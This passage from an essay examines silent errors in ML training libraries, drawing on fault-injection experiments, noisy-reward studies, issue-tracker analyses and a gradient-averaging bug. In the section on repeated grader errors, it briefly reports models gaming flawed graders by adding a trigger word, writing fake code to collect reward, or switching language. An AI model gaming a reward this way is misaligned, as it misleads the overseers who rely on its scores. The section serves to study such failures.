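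The extremes are also less likely than they look, because the error rate and the share of errors that matter both depend on what counts as an error. A broad definition, like Hatton's, gives a high rate but includes many harmless faults. Counting only mistakes that a careful reader of the paper would report gives a much lower rate, and a larger share of those mistakes matter. Combining the rate from a broad definition with the share from a narrow one therefore overestimates the number of errors that matter.

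The re-analyses make it possible to use a narrow definition for both. One reported error per 22,000 lines gives 0.45 errors in 10,000 lines. If about 40% of these errors could affect the result, as with the flagged psychology articles, 0.18 remain. If between 20% and 60% of the code runs, the chance that an error affects a given kind of run is between about 4% and 10%. This estimate is still crude. It leaves out errors that the readers missed, which makes it too low, but a library gets more testing than a script for one paper, which probably makes it too high. It also leaves out errors in the software the trainer depends on, such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed.

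### The reply from climate models

The best-known evidence against this view comes from climate science. Pipitone and Easterbrook studied three leading climate models, which are among the largest scientific programs. They used bug reports and the notes attached to code changes to count the problems that developers had fixed, then divided that count by the amount of code. All three models had very low defect densities compared with well-known open-source projects of similar size.

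The models' developers seem to have earned some of this. The paper summarises an earlier study by Easterbrook and Johns of the UK Met Office's climate centre, where a few code owners guarded each part of the model and changes had to pass a review. The scientists also compared the outputs of two versions bit by bit to check whether a change meant to leave the results alone had altered them. The flipped sign in OpenAI's code in 2019 came in with a change that was also meant to leave results alone.

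But a low count of fixed defects can also mean that few people looked. Shape of Code makes this objection, noting that the open-source projects in the comparison included the Apache web server, which has millions of users, while a climate model tends to run at one site. Climate scientists also face the oracle problem, so they have less chance of recognising a defect when they see its effects. Easterbrook himself wrote that there were "a whole bunch of reasons" why the result "may well be meaningless" for large simulations. The low count is especially weak evidence about silent errors, because they never reach a bug tracker.

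A better reply is that a real fault need not change a conclusion. *Notes on fiber length measurements*, for example, describes a bug in open-source neuroscience software caused by one mistaken assumption. The bug had a substantial effect on another group's numbers but did not change the fundamental conclusions. The minor problems in the psychology articles also support this reply. It accepts that errors survive and disputes only how much they matter, which is also what most affects the estimate above.

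### From scientific software to training libraries

The oracle problem applies fully to a complete training run, but much less to its parts. A developer can work out the loss for two short answers by hand, or check that accumulating gradients gives the same update as processing the full batch. Shape of Code similarly recommended breaking climate models into pieces small enough for someone to work out the correct behaviour of each. If an error survives in such a piece of a training library, probably nobody wrote the test, though they could have.

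Hatton's fault rates don't apply well to training libraries. A C or Fortran program can read a variable that has no value yet and continue with whatever is in memory. Python, which most training libraries are written in, normally stops with an error message. The mistakes that matter in a trainer, such as a wrong average or a missing minus sign, are valid code in any language, so Hatton's tools would not have detected them.

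The seismic experiment is more relevant, although training libraries are less independent than the nine packages were because they share layers and copied code. Two libraries may agree because they inherited the same mistake. Hatton warns that even independently written programs can fail together, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson.

His results also complicate Raymond's argument for frequent releases. Successive versions of one continually improved seismic package agreed with each other to only one or two significant figures. Some of the differences will have come from corrections, but each release can also introduce new errors. Because TRL changes so often, years of wide use are weaker evidence that its current version is correct than they would be for a program that had stayed the same.

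The largest difference from the economics papers is that an error in a shared trainer affects everyone who runs it with the same settings. Each economics paper had its own code, so a mistake in one didn't affect the others. If a particular combination of settings has a 5% chance of error, there is a 5% chance that every paper using those settings is wrong. Ten research groups can run the same method, get similar scores and take this as confirmation, when all ten have repeated the same mistake.

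## The view that most surviving errors do little harm

The estimate for a 10,000-line trainer depended mostly on how many errors change a result. The third view is that few do, because later training steps can make up for a step that goes slightly wrong. If the finished model performs as well as it should, an error in its training code may not matter much.

Few people defend this view as a general principle, but many act on it. Someone who connects a training library to new hardware, sees the reward rise and carries on treats successful learning as evidence that the code is right. Gou and Lu (2026) admit in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* that they had done this themselves. They trained on simulators running on other machines, and their evidence that the data arrived correctly "was that the policy still learned". Tyagi, Hukerikar and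 colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-PRISM* a similar "widely held intuition" about faulty hardware. Training already involves a lot of chance, the code usually caps the size of each update, and the large number of updates dilutes an isolated mistake.

For one kind of error there is also a mathematical argument. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results that served as rewards. In one version, they inverted the results for a whole group of answers with probability p. GRPO compares each answer with its group, so inverting the group turns every advantage A into −A. The average advantage is then

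(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With p at 20%, the model gets 0.6A, a weaker signal in the right direction. The model scored 0.890 without noise. Its score was less than a point lower with noise of up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the true loss at 20% could be almost 3 points. The pattern of the noise also mattered. When the team inverted 10% of the answers separately instead of whole groups, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

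### Faults between a simulator and its trainer

Gou and Lu tested the view with fault injection, deliberately putting errors into code to see which checks reveal them. In RL for robots, a simulator sends the trainer an observation, receives an action and sends back a reward. The two programs often run separately, and Gou and Lu placed their faults where data passes between them.

The experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum (Pendulum), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), hopping on one (Hopper), and pushing an object to a goal with a 7-joint arm (Pusher). All four used the same trainer, the Stable-Baselines3 library running PPO, a popular RL method that GRPO builds on.

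There were 21 kinds of boundary fault on each task except Hopper, which had 23. Some replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, with the value from the previous step, or with the value from another copy of the simulator. Others rounded a value, skipped a step or wrongly reported the end of an episode. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the total reward. Two further faults affected only the trainer's log. Each fault was tested at three rates, changing one value in the whole run, 1% of the values or all of them. Pendulum also had runs at 0.1% and 10%. Each combination of task, fault and rate was run with three random seeds, which made 900 runs with a boundary fault.

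Gou and Lu compared five checks:

| Check | What it flags | Boundary-fault runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gain threshold | The return rises by less than a fixed amount, 500 on Pendulum | At most 10% at doses up to 10% of values; 33–48% with every value wrong |
| Seed spread | The final return is over three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs | At most 21%, unless every value was wrong |
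| Byte identity | The final weights differ at all from a fault-free run with the same seed | 888 of 900 |
| Episode record | The trainer's log disagrees with a record of episodes kept beside the simulator | Mostly those that changed rewards or the ends of episodes |
| Step ledger | The two sides' records of any single step differ | All 585 in which Gou and Lu kept one |

The first two checks resemble what most researchers do, and they missed most of the faults. On Pendulum, the gain threshold caught 1 of the 21 kinds of fault when up to 10% of values were wrong, and 9 when every value was wrong.

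The step ledger used one piece of code beside the simulator to record each observation the simulator gave, each action it received and what it returned, and a second piece to record what the trainer received and sent. Comparing the two records step by step revealed every boundary fault and located the first wrong value. On each of three tasks, the ledger raised no false alarms in the 27 runs without a boundary fault, and on Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time. Gou and Lu point out that the ledger had to succeed, because they defined a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the check adds little training time and works in practice, including across two machines. The check would not reveal a mistake inside the trainer, such as a wrong loss.

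The most important result for the third view comes from Gou and Lu's tests of the finished policies, the models that choose the actions. They tested each policy for 50 episodes in a simulator without faults. Of the 900 training runs, 728 had passed both the gain threshold and the seed-spread check, and 723 of these produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. The other five runs were all on Pendulum, each with a different combination of fault and dose.

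Even those five runs may have scored low by chance. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 1% of healthy runs would fall this far below the mean. That would be two or three of the 255 Pendulum runs that passed, and about seven of all 728. The two curve checks were also much better at finding harm than at finding faults. Another 106 runs produced policies below the line, and each had been flagged by at least one of the checks.

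This comes closest to measuring the share of errors that change the result but still look plausible, the factor that dominated the previous section's estimate. Five runs in 900 is about 0.6%, towards the low end of the 0.1% to 5% range used there. It is only a rough guide, because Gou and Lu chose the faults and the doses. Most of the doses were also smaller than a typical software error, which affects every value that passes through the faulty line.

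The three-standard-deviation threshold also allows large losses on a noisy task. On Hopper, the logged returns had a standard deviation of 259 across seeds. If the clean tests varied as much, a policy could lose more than 700 points and still count as unharmed.

### Why random seeds hide a fault

The two curve checks missed so much because runs without any fault already differ from each other. Gou and Lu measured how far a single changed value moved the final return, compared with a fault-free run on the same seed:

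| Task | Median change from one wrong value | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 0.7 | 1.9 |

On Pendulum, a standard deviation of 11 means that two fault-free runs with different seeds typically end about 10 points apart. A change of 15 is not much larger, and the seed-spread check flags only differences above 33. Someone who sees a return 15 points lower than they hoped cannot tell whether the cause is a fault or an unlucky seed.

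One wrong value among tens of thousands can change the result because training can amplify very small differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image recognition network twice under identical conditions, except that they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 10 percentage points apart. By the end, both were close to 90%, but the networks had different weights and gave different answers on some images. Over many runs, such changes produced nearly as much variation as all the usual sources of randomness combined.

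A single wrong value therefore affects training much as a new random seed does. It can raise the return as easily as lower it, so the 15-point difference on Pendulum should not be counted as harm from the fault. For the same reason, the fact that the weights differed in 888 of Gou and Lu's runs does not show that the policy got worse.

A fault that lowers every run's score by the same amount does harm, but the drop can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs with the fault and 16 without it. Detecting a drop half that size takes more than 60 of each. Training a language model costs far more than training an agent to control a pendulum, and researchers often report only one or three runs.

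Some errors survive even though variation between seeds doesn't hide them. The DeepSpeed error lowered a model's score by about 5 points on average in the tests by Limozin and colleagues, several times the variation between seeds. DeepSpeed users could have noticed a drop that large if they had had a correct run to compare with.

### A sound policy with a false record

Both sides can use Gou and Lu's result. A defender of the third view can say that someone who wants to use a robot needs a working policy, and that people nearly always got one, unless the learning curve warned them. A critic can reply that a paper consists of the record of the experiment, that this record was often false, and that the check most people rely on didn't reveal it.

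Four of the 21 kinds of fault changed rewards, which the trainer's log adds up and reports. If the reported numbers count as part of a "result", far more than 0.6% of errors change it. In the most extreme case, Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero. On Pendulum, zero is the best possible return, so the log showed a perfect score for policies that actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The gain threshold flagged this because the curve was flat, but a reader who saw only the final number would have been badly misled.

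Gou and Lu found a milder version in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks. For every episode after a simulator's first, one mode of version 1.3 left out the first reward and counted one step too few. In a test where every episode had a return of 15 and a length of 5, the log showed 14 and 4 for most of them. The error did not affect the policy. But if a researcher ran one method in this mode and an equally good method in another, the log would show a difference between them.

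In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) report a similar mixture in their own software, which compares ways of assigning electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. Every second, the program counted each car that couldn't get a place as a new rejection. In one set of runs, it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 cars.

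A second defect affected the comparison between learning methods. The program used one random-number generator both for station failures and for the methods' own random choices. Two methods with the same seed therefore faced different failures, although a shared seed was meant to give them the same conditions. Moumni and colleagues ran 56 new simulations, half with the defect and half without, to see whether it had affected an earlier comparison of two reward designs, which had found no reliable difference. Correcting the defect did not detectably change that result. Because they ran only seven seeds per setting, they call this "evidence of no detected effect, not evidence of no effect".

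### Details that decided a comparison

A common defence of surviving errors is that they cancel out when both sides of a comparison share them. But the two sides can easily differ, as happened in earlier RL research. PPO appeared in 2017 as a successor to TRPO, and its higher scores seemed to come from a new way of limiting how far each update could move the policy. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine further changes in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. The TRPO code used for comparison lacked these changes, which included rescaling the rewards, clipping extreme observations and lowering the learning rate during training.

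Engstrom and colleagues then trained both methods with and without such changes, using at least 80 runs for each average. On Hopper, the scores were:

| | Without the extra changes | With them |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| PPO | 2,142 | 2,513 |

Switching from TRPO to PPO raised the score by at most 99 points, while adding the small changes raised it by about 370 to 420. On a harder task, controlling a simulated humanoid, TRPO with the changes scored 1,030, compared with 806 for standard PPO.

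These changes were deliberate improvements, so the study doesn't show how much damage errors do. But it does show that small differences in code can affect the results of training, and that a difference in the code for only one of the methods being compared can be mistaken for an improvement in the method itself. An error cancels out only if both methods run the same faulty code and it harms them equally. Engstrom and colleagues had a bug in their own first implementation of the two methods, which they thank Chloe Hsu for finding.

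### Repeated errors in language models

Gou and Lu warn that their result may not hold outside the conditions they tested. All four tasks were simulations with dense rewards, which give the policy feedback at nearly every step. Gou and Lu used one trainer and three seeds, and the simulators output positions and speeds instead of images. In GRPO, by contrast, a language model usually gets one reward for an entire answer, so one wrong reward affects every token in it.

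Research on wrong rewards in language models is closer to alignment training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 such studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Some models tolerate much random error. One Qwen model trained with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions scored 72.0 on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 without errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

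Some of the evidence for this tolerance was itself flawed. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that models in earlier work seemed to learn well from wrong answers mainly because some of those answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, 16.4% of the answers in one supposedly wrong set were right. Training on answers that really were wrong lowered performance by 9.0 points.

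Random error is also a poor model of a software error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question was used, so the errors tended to cancel over many steps, and they say that their experiments don't cover a grader with persistent blind spots. A faulty line of code makes the same mistake every time. Tyagi and colleagues make this objection to the intuition about hardware. They simulated defective chips in 7,664 training runs and found that models withstood rare faults, but that faults in some parts of the chip could ruin training even at moderate rates.

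Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested repeated errors directly, using TRL to train two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. Random errors in the grader mostly slowed their learning. The researchers then made the grader accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to begin its answers with it and stopped improving at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and its score fell to 0.6%.

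The overall error rate didn't predict the damage. A grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one stopped the models from improving further. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept errors on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse. The models presumably learned to aim too high or too low.

An error of this kind is dangerous when the model can learn to exploit it, but many errors in training libraries can't be exploited. For example, a wrong average across micro-batches distorts the updates without rewarding any particular behaviour, and is probably closer to the faults that Gou and Lu's policies survived. A wrong reward function is closer to the "python" case.

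Results with language-model graders give the third view some support. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with graders of different quality. Two cheap graders led to average scores only 1 and 3 points below the best. But an 8-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers got worse with training, even though its verdicts had agreed fairly well with those of much stronger models.

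### Properties outside the score

These experiments all measure harm by a score on the task, but alignment researchers often care about something the score doesn't measure. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model's score recovered after a delay because the model had learned to answer in Chinese. Anyone watching only the score would have seen slow but successful training.

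An error in the KL penalty raises the same problem, because a model can drift without losing any reward. Engstrom and colleagues found something similar in PPO, which is supposed to keep the ratio between new and old probabilities within a fixed range. In their tests the ratios regularly went outside the range, and this could not be seen from the rewards. An error that lets the reward depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, could also make that reasoning less honest without lowering the score.

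Hardware errors in pretraining offer a parallel. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared runs on healthy and faulty hardware and found that the loss stayed similar while the weights drifted apart. Even tiny changes during training can make weights diverge, so this doesn't show that the models behaved differently in any way that mattered. But a normal loss is weak evidence that they behaved the same.

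OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unwanted change in behaviour that the usual measurements missed. The company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, because one of the rewards used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, and the habit also spread to responses without it. The fault was in what the reward favoured, and OpenAI doesn't describe any mistake in the training code. But it contrasts the case with bugs that show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training measurement. Users and employees noticed the goblins by reading what the models wrote, and OpenAI had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, by the time it found the cause.

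## What issue trackers show about discovery

A project's issue tracker is the public list where users describe problems and maintainers discuss and close them. Reports of silent errors should be common there if open code exposes its errors, and rare if silent errors survive wide use. Researchers have gone through the trackers of several machine-learning libraries and found many silent errors. It is much harder to tell from a tracker how many errors nobody has reported.

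### How a tracker study is made

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied TensorFlow, a general library for neural networks, through Keras, the simpler interface on top of it. They collected all 1,168 closed issues that had both the bug and Keras labels. They left out open issues because those may turn out to be misunderstandings, and developers have usually given their judgment by the time an issue is closed.

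The team then kept an issue only if the developers had accepted it as a real bug, somebody had reproduced it, the program kept running despite it, and a later version no longer had it. To check that a bug had been reproduced, the team relied mostly on the short programs that users had attached to their reports.

Three members of the team read all the issues separately and voted on each. They rejected 1,032 unanimously and accepted 57 unanimously. After discussion, they also accepted 26 of the 38 issues with two votes and none of the 41 with one. They then removed six: three duplicates, two user mistakes and one issue that had closed without agreement. That left 77 silent bugs, or 6.6% of the issues.

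Such studies use several readers because deciding what counts as silent takes judgment. But simple agreement between readers can be misleading. Suppose two readers each pick 10% of the issues at random. They will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both said no. Researchers therefore report a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

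Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two readers in the example agreed on 91% of the issues, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Tambon and colleagues reached 0.705 when three of them selected bugs, using a version of kappa for three readers, and 0.758 when two of them rated how serious each bug was. These are good values, but they show only that the readers applied the same definition.

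### Seventy-seven silent errors in Keras

The team sorted the bugs into seven kinds, which they call scenarios, and gave each bug one of four impact levels. A level 1 bug affects only what appears on the screen. A level 2 bug gives the user wrong information about the model but doesn't affect the model itself. A level 3 bug changes how the model works, such as its settings or speed, with little effect on its output. A level 4 bug changes the model's results.

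| Scenario | Bugs | Example | Level of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | The reported loss gave a small last batch the same weight as a full one | 2 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | A user set the learning rate to 0 during training, but the weights kept changing | 3 |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | A progress bar printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs | 1 |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | Accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when a user saved a model and loaded it again | 4 |
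| Wrong shape | 6 | Keras reported the wrong dimensions for a layer's output | 2 |
| Performance degradation | 4 | Repeated evaluation used more and more memory | 3 |
| Wrong structure | 3 | Wrapping a model in another layer created duplicate layers | 2 |

In the first example, a batch of two items had a mean loss of 10, and the last batch, with one item, had a loss of 9. Keras reported 9.5, the average of the two batch losses, but the average over the three items was 9.67. Only the reported number was wrong, because training used a different calculation.

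At least 19 of the 77 bugs reached level 4. Thirteen were wrong calculations and six were faults in saving or reloading. So people do notice and publicly report silent errors, including serious ones.

The team also surveyed developers by emailing 4,187 people and posting on Reddit. Of the 103 who answered, 72.8% thought silent bugs were a bigger problem than bugs that stop a program. Because so few people answered, this may mainly reflect the opinions of those who had already been affected by a silent bug.

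The bugs sampled from the tracker may not reflect what users run into. In the survey, 55% of respondents had met performance degradation, more than any other scenario, yet it made up only 5% of the sample. Across all seven scenarios, the correlation between how often respondents had met a kind of bug and how often it appeared in the sample was −0.24, which is close to no relationship with only seven points. One respondent wrote of a wrong parameter setting, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

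### Bugs in distributed training frameworks

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied software closer to alignment training. They collected 308 resolved bugs: 168 from DeepSpeed, 131 from the similar framework Colossal-AI, and 9 from Megatron-LM. Each was a closed issue with a bug label and a link to the change that fixed it.

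Two of the researchers developed their categories on 40% of the bugs, then labelled the rest separately in four rounds, with a third person settling disagreements. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.5 in the first round, above 0.8 in the second and above 0.9 in the last two. Much of this agreement therefore came from discussing early disagreements, and a single reader could have produced rather different numbers.

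The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and build failures, in which the software would not install or start. Incorrect functionality means that the program runs normally but gives wrong output, which is close to the definition of a silent error. For example, Colossal-AI's prompt-loading code kept supplying the same prompts, and DeepSpeed updated the learning rate in the wrong order, so the optimizer still used the default value. For a rough idea of how common such bugs are, *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, of which 24.3% gave incorrect results without a crash.

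The main root causes were misuse of another component's functions, configuration errors, incorrect implementations and missing input checks. Almost every cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so symptoms were little help in locating the cause. For example, DeepSpeed users saw warnings from a feature they had turned off and suspected a bug in the warnings. In fact, DeepSpeed had mixed up two 16-bit number formats while sending data between processors, which made some gradients infinite.

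About 48% of the fixes changed no more than ten lines, and 20% changed more than 50. Only about 6% of the bugs stayed open for over a month and drew more than ten comments. These figures fit Torvalds's remark that finding a problem is harder than fixing it, but Yu and colleagues started measuring only once a bug had been reported, so they leave out the time it took to find.

Reproducing a bug can also take expensive equipment. One bug appeared only when a user trained a large model on eight high-end graphics processors in a machine with a terabyte of memory. Another user tried to reproduce it on a smaller machine, but the run hung for an hour without showing the error. Thousands of people may use DeepSpeed, but few of them could have confirmed that report.

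### What is known about reinforcement-learning libraries

No comparable study of bugs in RL or other post-training libraries seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest is Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), mainly a study of which published methods reach seven frameworks, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. Pan also searched 7,075 issues and discussions for reports of training failures. Keywords picked out 648, and one reader found that 48 of these described a failure the user had seen in a run. In 23 of the 48, training had collapsed or diverged without a known cause. Another 12 concerned a mismatch between the probabilities computed by the program that generates answers and those computed by the program that trains the model.

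Pan checked the keywords by reading 250 of the 6,427 threads they had not picked out and found no failure reports. By the usual statistical rule, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%, or about 77 more reports across those 6,427 threads. Pan's count of 48 is also not the number of silent errors, because it covers training failures, which can have many causes besides a mistake in the library, and leaves out ordinary bug reports.

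Individual reports show that users do find silent errors in these libraries. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists several. In verl, the training code inserted an empty reasoning block into the model's turns, although the program that generated the answers had never received one. This shifted the token mask by tens of tokens in conversations of about 40,000 tokens. In another verl case, the model's answers silently came back as empty text and training continued. An OpenRLHF user reported that reward curves diverged between two versions of vLLM, a text-generation program, with the same seed.

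RL libraries usually generate answers with vLLM or SGLang. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 issues involving silent errors in these programs and finds that the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a model that wrote normal-looking text but scored worse on benchmarks. About 19% of the causes were rounding problems, with no mistake in the program's logic.

Research on RL failures has also used artificial faults. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, put 16 types of fault into OpenRLHF runs and tested whether a monitor could recognise them. Such tests can show which faults a monitor detects, but they provide little evidence about which errors users find on their own, because the researchers chose the faults.

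### How long discovery takes and who reports the error

These studies contain much more evidence about repair than about discovery. Tambon and colleagues measured the time from a bug's report to its fix. The median was 60 days and the slowest fix took over a year, with developers generally fixing the more serious kinds of bug sooner. Measuring the time to discovery would also require finding when the error entered the code, for example by running the reporter's program on older and older versions until one gave the right result.

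The best data on the age of silent bugs still comes from PyTorch, where most of the 31 that Zhang and colleagues found were more than three years old. But old bugs are not necessarily harmful. Seven of the 31 produced misleading messages, while only four produced wrong outputs and one a wrong gradient.

Other errors were found much faster, after about two weeks for the Gemma problems and less than a year for TRL's KL penalty. These times can't be averaged with the PyTorch figure, because one sample leaves out errors that nobody has reported and the other leaves out errors that users have already reported. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 errors enter a library on the same day, users report 50 within a month, and nobody notices the rest. Three years later, a study of the issue tracker would find that discovery takes less than a month, while a tool that looks for unreported errors would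 find only three-year-old ones.

Nobody seems to have counted how many reports of silent errors come from ordinary users, maintainers or people reimplementing a method. Tambon and colleagues call the reporters "users", which could include all three groups. Pan suggests separating them by counting anyone who has previously merged a change into the project as a maintainer, but used this rule for proposals to add methods, not for bug reports.

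For now, there are only examples of how these errors are found. The Han brothers, for instance, found errors while reimplementing Gemma. Limozin and colleagues think the two errors they describe are hard to detect without comparing frameworks. Developers also find errors in their own systems. *LoongSage* (2026), which presents an RL framework, describes a set of weights that had the same dimensions in the training and generating programs but a different layout in memory. Each update corrupted the weights without reporting an error.

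People who train models for a living may record their discoveries outside issue trackers. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on failed RL runs, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A study limited to issue trackers will miss what people write up in books, papers and private notes.

### Why trackers cannot give a detection rate

An issue tracker records at most the silent errors that people have found. It can't by itself give the detection rate, which is the share of all silent errors that people find, because the total includes errors nobody has reported.

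The 6.6% from Keras could have more than one explanation. Assume for simplicity that every issue describes a genuine bug. If a library has equal numbers of silent and loud bugs, and users report 6% of the silent ones and 85% of the loud ones, silent bugs will make up 6.6% of the reports (6 out of 91). The share could also be 6.6% if silent bugs are rare and users report both kinds equally often. The tracker alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a critic of open code could cite the first and a defender the second.

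Even the number of bugs found is uncertain, because projects use labels differently. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects and concluded that about a third of those labelled as bugs were something else, such as feature requests. Among the three distributed frameworks, Colossal-AI labels failures of its automated release system as bugs, while DeepSpeed gives them a separate label. Megatron-LM contributed only nine bugs to the sample, but that probably reflects how its developers use labels and links. Wen and colleagues traced 27 problems to components that training frameworks depend on, and most were in Megatron-LM or the software that connects models to it.

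Developers fix some bugs without anyone filing an issue, so a study of issues will miss them. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) avoids this by starting from 313 code changes that fixed bugs in two language-model libraries. It concludes that most of the bugs had escaped detection because the tests were inadequate, including their checks of whether an output was right. However, a study of fixes leaves out errors that nobody has fixed.

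Silent errors can disappear by accident. Tambon and colleagues found a precise fix for only 29 of their 77 bugs. Most of the others stopped appearing in a later version, probably because developers had changed the same code for another reason. If an unreported error disappears this way, the people who used the old version will never learn that it affected them.

### Estimating the errors that are still hidden

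Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many in a new catch are marked.

Take a library whose tracker contains 40 silent errors. A team that hasn't read the tracker audits the code and finds 30, of which 12 are also in the tracker. All these numbers are invented. The tracker contained 12 of the team's 30 errors, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all errors, its 40 errors are 40% of the total, which must be about 100. In general,

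N ≈ (A × B) / M

where A is the number in the tracker, B the number from the audit, M the number in both, and N the estimated total. Together the tracker and the audit contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain hidden. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If M were 8, the total would be 150, and if it were 16, the total would be 75.

The calculation assumes that errors in the tracker are as likely to turn up in the audit as errors outside it. This is rarely true, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the library has 300 silent errors, of which 100 leave some trace, such as a strange loss curve, and 200 leave none that users or auditors would recognise. The tracker contains 40 of the 100 that leave a trace, the audit finds 30 of the same 100, and 12 appear in both. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is still 100, and it misses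 the 200 errors that matter most for the argument about silent errors.

Auditors who take hints from the tracker also make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If users run only common settings while auditors concentrate on rare ones, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Zhang and colleagues' 31 bugs can't be used for this estimate because they were all previously unknown, so the overlap is zero by definition. In a better audit, auditors would record every error they found, known or not, and would search in a way that differs from ordinary use, for example with TTrace, a tool that compares a distributed run with a trusted one.

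Wen and colleagues come closest to providing real numbers. In September and October 2026, they checked three training frameworks with five models for Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Of the 61, 42 had a fix or a report in the affected project. Wen and colleagues had been the first to raise eight of these, so other people had fixed or reported the remaining 34, or 56% of the 61. If their search was independent of public reporting, public reporting would have caught about 56% of all the problems in this software.

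They don't say how many of the 34 were silent. If all 29 loud problems were among them, only 5 of the 32 silent ones were, or 16%. Since loud problems are easier to notice, the share for silent problems is probably between 16% and 56%. This range depends on the searches being independent, and some of the public reports may have come after Amazon's check. The models were also new, so users had had little time to find problems. Repeating the count a year later, with silent and loud problems counted separately, would give much better evidence of what public reporting finds.

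## One averaging error in many libraries

Some errors stay in shared code for years after someone reports them. A well-documented example is an averaging error in gradient accumulation, the method of splitting a batch into micro-batches to save memory. Many libraries averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results, which gives the wrong loss when micro-batches contain different numbers of tokens. The first known report dates from 2021. The main fixes came in October 2024, and at least two libraries still had the error in April 2026.

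### Two ways to average

Suppose a batch consists of two micro-batches. The first has 10 answer tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and the second has 90 answer tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The faulty rule gives

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

But the SFT loss is an average over all the answer tokens in the batch, which is

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

The faulty rule gives the first micro-batch half of the total weight, although it has only a tenth of the tokens. Each of its tokens therefore affects the update nine times as much as a token in the second micro-batch.

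For K micro-batches, where the kth has nₖ tokens and a mean loss of mₖ, the two rules are

faulty loss = (1/K) Σ mₖ

correct loss = Σ nₖmₖ / Σ nₖ

With a little algebra, the difference becomes

correct loss − faulty loss = Cov(n, m) / n̄

where n̄ is the average number of tokens in a micro-batch and Cov(n, m) is the covariance, which is negative if longer micro-batches tend to have lower losses. In the example it is −20, and −20 / 50 gives the difference of −0.4. If length and loss are unrelated, the reported loss comes out right. The gradient can still be wrong, because the same formula applies separately to each of its components.

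The error also occurs without gradient accumulation when several processors share a batch. Each processor averages over its own tokens, and the software then averages the processors' gradients. To correct this, Limozin and colleagues have each processor add up its token losses, divide by the total number of tokens on all processors, and multiply by the number of processors. The multiplication cancels the later averaging step's division by the number of processors. If one processor has the 10 tokens and another has the 90, they get losses of 0.4 and 1.8, which average to 1.1.

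### Where the shortcut was correct

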